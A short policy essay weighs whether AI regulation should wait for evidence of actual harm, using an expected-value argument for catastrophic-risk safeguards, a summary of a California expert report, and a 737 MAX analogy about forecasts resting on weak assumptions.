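People who want evidence of harm before regulation have a serious argument. A rule based on a hypothetical danger may target the wrong thing, impose costs and be hard to remove. It may also protect large companies from competition. Kahn and Forlini reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accused the leading laboratories of seeking complicated safety rules that only they could follow. If a small chance of an enormous disaster is enough to justify a rule, anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

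The best argument against waiting for evidence of actual harm is that, for a rare catastrophe, it arrives too late to be useful. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth the money if the yearly chance without it is above 0.2%. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance was lower than that. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof without requiring disclosure gives them a reason not to look for it.

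Bommasani and colleagues take a position between these two. In their California report, they accept that policy needs evidence, but they count modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that medicine can often demand randomized trials because its scientific foundations are stronger, while the science of evaluating AI is still immature. They also note that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and they do not argue for or against any particular bill.

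This broader standard seems right for catastrophic risks, since the 737 MAX analysis shows that a forecast can justify action before the next disaster. But it makes the quality of the evidence more important, because a simulation can rest on an assumption as weak as the FAA's about pilots. A regulator should therefore publish the assumptions, have outsiders test them, and calculate how its decision would change if they were wrong.
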